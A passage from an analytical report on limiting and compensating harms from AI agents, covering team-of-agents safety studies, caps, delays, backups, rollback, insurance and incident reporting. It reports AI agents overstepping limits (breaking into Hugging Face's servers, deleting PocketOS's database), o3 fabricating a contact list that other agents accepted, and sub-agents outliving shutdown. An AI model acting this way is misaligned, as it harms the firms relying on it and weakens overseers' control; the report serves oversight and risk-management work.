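Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on its own part, so teams tested the finished program less often, and when an agent noticed a problem, the team was less likely to fix it. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team on average across the models. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fits the news task less well, because these behaviours consistently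 explained part of the gap there only with Opus 4.7.

A group chat and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought most teams close to the level of a single agent, although Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task.

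The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but scored better than the single agent when they had an independent ethics lead. Most other models showed smaller gaps.

The study covers only Claude models. The goals were incompatible by design, so the gaps may be smaller in jobs where a team can be both safe and cheap. The study used a language model to assess from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program or ignored a problem, and that model had access to the outcome of each run.

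The results are weaker evidence for the fourth premise than they may seem. A tier scheme would probably have blocked nothing, because the programmers were doing work they had permission to do. But anyone who ran the finished sepsis program on patients with known diagnoses would have seen that it missed many cases. The risk was therefore discoverable, and a fairly simple change in how the team was organised reduced it. The risk is harder to predict. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company can't assume that a team that did well in one job will be safe in the next.

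### Agents that belong to different organisations

The company that runs a team of agents can test the whole team. Reid and colleagues are more concerned about agents from different organisations, because no single organisation can test or control all of them. On the open internet, an agent may not be able to tell whose agent it is dealing with. Problems between agents often develop only over many rounds of interaction, so asking each agent a set of questions would not reveal them.

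A mistake can spread even among a few agents. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 episode in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

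In that case an investigator could trace the mistake to o3. Reid and colleagues also describe diffuse causation, in which harm results from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. Suppose 1,000 firms use purchasing agents, and a rumour spreads that a component may soon be scarce. Each agent orders 10% more than usual, which is within its limits and sensible for its own firm. Together, the orders cause the shortage. Every log is accurate, but no firm has all of them, and a manufacturer that has to stop production would struggle to find anyone to sue.

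Panic buying is a familiar problem, so this risk is known. The controls miss it because no firm can prevent the shortage alone. They also can't fully cover very large losses, even when everyone understood the danger, because victims can't recover more than the developer owns. Discoverability therefore only partly explains what the controls miss.

### Quotas and a shutdown switch

Some people think worries about undetected aims are exaggerated. Geopolitechs reports, without naming anyone, that many Chinese experts think the more alarming scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can still impose hard constraints through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown.

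This is a serious objection because some of these constraints work without anyone identifying the risk. An agent with €1,000 of credit can't spend €1 million, whether it tries to because of a forged email, a software fault or an aim nobody has detected. The experts' argument was about catastrophic loss of control, so it doesn't imply that quotas would prevent every ordinary mistake.

A quota limits only the quantity it measures. A credit ceiling has no effect on how many customers give up valid claims, and 1,000 agents that each stay within a modest budget can still cause a shortage together. Limits on access can also fail, as they did in OpenAI's tests.

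Shutdown works only if somebody notices the problem and can find every agent involved. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents may keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. They recommend passing the shutdown signal to all sub-agents and giving each one a limited lifetime, so that it stops even if nobody remembers it. These measures would help with agents that have gone out of control, but not with the complaints agent, because the company thinks it is doing a good job and has no reason to switch it off.

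### What each control can do about each kind of risk

| Control | Known | Findable | Hindsight | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation tiers | Can prevent harm if someone writes and enforces a rule | Can prevent harm once someone has searched | Can prevent the first harm only through default refusal or a general limit, and repeats through a new rule | Can prevent harm only through default refusal or a general limit |
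| Audit logs | Can show whether agents and people followed the rules | Can reveal near misses if someone reads them | Can help explain the harm if the necessary fields exist | May contain evidence that nobody looks for |
| Liability rules | Can compensate victims who trace the harm to a solvent party | Can do the same and reward a search | Can compensate victims under strict liability, unless the development-risk defence applies | Provide no compensation |

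The strong version of the argument, that the three controls cover only discoverable risks, is false. Default refusal can stop an action that nobody had recognised as dangerous, and strict liability can require compensation for harm caused by a defect that nobody could have found.

The premises support only the narrower conclusion that the three controls neither prevent harm nor compensate the victims when the harm results from permitted actions within every general limit, and nobody notices it or can connect it to an agent. The complaints agent example shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. A company can't find that out from a clean log and an absence of claims, because it would have both even if its agent were causing such harm.

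## Limits and compensation that do not require naming the risk

A firm can decide how much it can afford to lose without knowing what might go wrong. For example, it can limit how much its agent spends in a day, or buy insurance that pays out regardless of what caused the loss. Refusing every action that isn't explicitly permitted also protects against unknown dangers, but it doesn't restrict the permitted actions, which are the ones the fraudster used.

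### A daily cap

If an agent can spend at most *C* a day and it takes *D* days until someone notices a problem and stops it, then

direct loss ≤ *C* × *D*.

Suppose the firm lets the invoice agent pay out at most €2,000 a day on its own. Four of the fraudster's €480 invoices fit under that cap, and the fifth has to wait until the next day. If the firm discovers the fraud after three days, it has lost 12 × €480 = €5,760 instead of €8,640.

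The cap only slows the loss. All 18 payments go through in four and a half days, and in the original story the supplier didn't complain for weeks. A fraudster who kept sending invoices for 20 working days would collect €38,400. Noticing the fraud sooner therefore limits the loss as much as lowering the cap does. An employee who looked at each day's payments to recently changed accounts could stop the fraud after €1,920.

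Caps also delay legitimate payments. If the agent has €6,000 of genuine invoices to pay in one day at the end of each month, at €250 each, employees have to pay 16 of them by hand. At the earlier figure of €9 each, this costs €144 a month. The cap saves €2,880 if the firm finds the fraud after three days, so it saves money overall only if such a fraud happens more than once every 20 months. A higher cap at the end of the month would be cheaper, but a fraudster could learn to wait for it.

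The same formula applies to limits on speed and volume. An agent allowed to change 100 records an hour can damage at most 800 before an employee checks its work eight hours later. But a limit on the number of commands would not have protected PocketOS, because a single command deleted its database.

A cap limits how many records an agent can leak, but not the harm that follows from a leak. An agent that may send out 50 customer records a day exposes at most 150 people in three days. Stopping the agent then does not protect those 150 people, because whoever received the records can keep copying them.

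A cap on each agent does not limit the total loss across many agents. If 20,000 firms use agents built on the same model, each with a daily cap of €2,000, one flaw in the model could cost them €40 million a day in total without any firm exceeding its cap.

### Delays and backups

A firm can also hold each payment for a few days before the money leaves. With a delay of *d* days, the bound becomes

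direct loss ≤ *C* × max(0, *D* − *d*).

If the invoice firm holds payments for two days and finds the fraud after three, it can still cancel the last two days' payments and loses only the first day's, €1,920. The hold has to come before the transfer, since an instant euro payment arrives within seconds, and the agent must not be able to lift the hold. Suppliers will dislike waiting, but the firm could spare most of them by holding only payments to suppliers whose bank account has changed in the past month.

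Backups do the same for data, as long as the agent can't delete them, as it did at PocketOS. A nightly copy in a separate account, with a password the agent has no access to, would have limited the loss there to a day of bookings. This takes storage and some staff time, because someone has to test that the copy works. Backups also fail against slow damage. If an agent has been corrupting records for 60 days and the firm keeps copies for 30, every copy contains errors.

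### Rollback, and what nobody can undo

Banks already void some fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down posts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending this to agents, with tools that reverse an action and a standard way to request the reversal. The administrators of a channel that agents use to communicate could unsend a message that hijacks every agent that reads it. Two users could also let their agents trade on condition that an independent monitor may reverse the deal if one agent has manipulated the other.

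Somebody has to bear the cost of each reversal, including the labour of reviewing requests. An online shop can't easily predict demand if agents' orders keep being reversed, so it may refuse to take part. The paper suggests that governments could intervene where the benefits exceed the costs, as the United States did by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges.

The paper also lists leaks of sensitive information among the actions that rollback might help with. That seems too hopeful, except where the recipient hasn't opened the message yet.

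| Action | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Yes, if a copy exists that the agent could not reach |
| Making a bank transfer | Easily before the money leaves, afterwards only if it can still be recovered |
| Publishing a harmful software package | Partly, because taking it down doesn't clean the systems that installed it |
| Emailing a false accusation | No, although the sender can correct it |
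| Leaking a medical record | No |
| Injuring a person | No |

For the last three, prevention and compensation are the only options.

### Compensation without proof of fault

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Money set aside in advance could spare a victim in that position a long dispute.

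Compulsory insurance is the most familiar way to secure compensation without naming the risk. Massachusetts made car owners insure their liability in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require liability insurance from AI companies, as they do for nuclear power. This ensures that there is money to collect, but an ordinary liability policy pays only if the insured company is liable. Victims would still have to prove fault unless the law also made the company strictly liable. The two measures depend on each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they couldn't insure against it or otherwise manage it.

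A pooled fund can pay for losses without anyone being liable. Afroze proposes a scheme for AI agents inspired by the mutual clubs in which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. Suppose each of the 20,000 firms has a 0.5% chance a year of losing €8,640, independently of the others. Together they would have about 100 losses in an average year and almost never more than 130. A yearly contribution of €60 from each firm would raise €1.2 million, enough to cover the €1.12 million that 130 losses would cost.

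A bond is money that a company deposits with a third party before its agent starts work. If the software company behind the invoice agent wanted to guarantee €8,640 to each of its 500 customers, it would have to deposit €4.32 million. At 6% interest, this would cost €259,200 a year, or €518 per customer, more than eight times the contribution to the fund. In return, the bond could cover all 500 customers even if they each lost €8,640 at once. Whoever holds the bond also needs a rule for when to pay. The holder can easily check whether a payment went to an account that no employee had confirmed, but settling whether the invoice was false could take a lawsuit.

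Like full compensation from a developer, all three arrangements can make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. A fully insured firm saves €7.50 by not phoning a supplier about a changed account. If it has to bear 10% of the expected loss of €172.80, not phoning costs it €17.28 on average, so it should call. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests the same remedy for rollbacks, where users could pay a premium or a share of the cost.

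### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. The first large change came from Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) records new clauses on generative AI and announces plans for optional exclusions in policies for small businesses and farms.

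Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when these arise out of generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. The exclusions make no difference to the invoice firm's €8,640 loss, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover money sent to a fraudster. But if the agent had falsely accused a supplier of fraud, either of the first two exclusions might have removed cover the firm would otherwise have had.

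W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further by excluding claims involving AI from its cover for directors' liability and professional errors. The exclusion, quoted by CSIS, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. On a literal reading, a defendant could lose its cover merely because the claimant alleges that AI was used.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and, citing the news site The Information, that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG, which obtained one, said it had no current plans to do so. In July, Verisk didn't know how many insurers were adopting its exclusion clauses, and it was already drafting further exclusions specifically for agents.

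Cyber insurers mostly kept their cover and clarified the wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most cyber policies are written for a security event such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it, so there may be no attacker and no unauthorised access. The invoice fraud involved an attacker but no break-in, so the firm might need a separate crime policy, which CSIS says most businesses don't carry.

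Some insurers sell cover for AI agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized firms in November 2026 that covers liability for AI agents, including scenarios outside standard cyber and general liability policies. Specialists such as Armilla and AIUC insure up to $25 million and $50 million per client, respectively. Munich Re's aiSure, offered since 2018, comes closest to insurance against unnamed risks. The insurer and the client agree on an error rate, and the policy pays if the system exceeds it. With an agreed limit of 0.6%, 18 wrong payments out of 1,000 would trigger the policy without anyone having to establish why the agent erred, though someone would still have to notice the errors.

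Outsiders can't easily tell how much protection all this provides. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found new cover for some threats and exclusions for others. They relied mainly on insurers' public statements, and warn that an insurer whose product page promises to cover an error may still not pay a given claim.

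### Why insurers struggle to set a price

An insurer normally sets a premium from past losses, but it has few to go on for AI agents. Suppose it has insured 200 firms for one year without a claim. By the rule of three, each firm's yearly chance of a loss is probably below 1.5%. The average yearly cost of covering an €8,640 loss could be anything from almost nothing to about €130 per firm. When the developer replaces the model, even this short record may no longer apply.

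The size of losses is no easier to predict. CSIS contrasts the C$812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot with a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". The low number of claims is good for clients, but it leaves insurers with little data for their calculations.

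Time and more clients would help with this problem unless the losses arrive together. If every loss in the fund with 20,000 members came from one flaw in a shared model, with a 0.5% chance each year of striking all the members at once, the average would still be 100 losses a year. But in the year it happened, the fund would owe €172.8 million, which is 144 years of contributions.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the physical example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes a whole batch of defective goods and produces thousands of identical claims. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few underlying models the one clearly new problem for insurers among the threats they studied. AIUC put the direct losses from a severe AI event at around $100 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The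 figure is for a scenario, not a forecast, and AIUC sells insurance against such losses.

Governments have helped cover losses of this kind before when private insurers could not. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism pool in 1993. In the American schemes, private insurance pays up to a set amount and the government helps fund compensation above it, so taxpayers carry part of the risk. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI but sees limits to the nuclear comparison. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, whereas businesses have built the same few AI models into millions of processes.

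Insurers may also do less for safety than their supporters hope. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped finance the attackers by reimbursing ransoms.

### Incident reports

Insurers and the firms they insure need to know what has gone wrong elsewhere. After OpenAI disclosed a break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found incidents it had missed.

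Suppose a flaw causes a loss once in every 1,000 years of use. A single firm will probably never suffer the loss, but 20,000 firms will suffer about 20 a year between them. If every victim reports it, the first report arrives after 18 days on average, and the other firms can start to look for the flaw. If only one victim in ten reports it, the first report takes about six months.

Companies hesitate to report incidents because a report can damage their reputation or become evidence in court. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points to aviation, where confidential reporting makes it easier to admit mistakes. It also proposes that agents file reports, because they may observe things that no company does. The company that runs one agent can't observe what that agent's messages do to someone else's agent. When an agent runs on its user's computer, the other parties it deals with may be the only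 independent witnesses. Agents could also flood such a system with false reports, so someone would have to pay to filter them.

Current reporting duties cover only part of this:

- EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
- The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.
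- Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents under the same Act.
- An American law of 2022 on reporting cyber incidents is limited to critical infrastructure.

The invoice firm would probably not have to report its loss under any of them. These reports also go to authorities, so other firms learn nothing from them unless an authority publishes a warning. CSIS proposes an AI incident database at NIST, the American standards agency, modelled on the aviation system. It considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one that would give insurers the loss data they lack. Public databases already exist, but according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, no government or company had committed to acting on what they contain.

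A published report can also help fraudsters. A database could withhold the exact wording of the forged email and publish only that the email changed a supplier's account and was followed by a series of payments just below the approval limit. That would be enough for another firm to search its own log.
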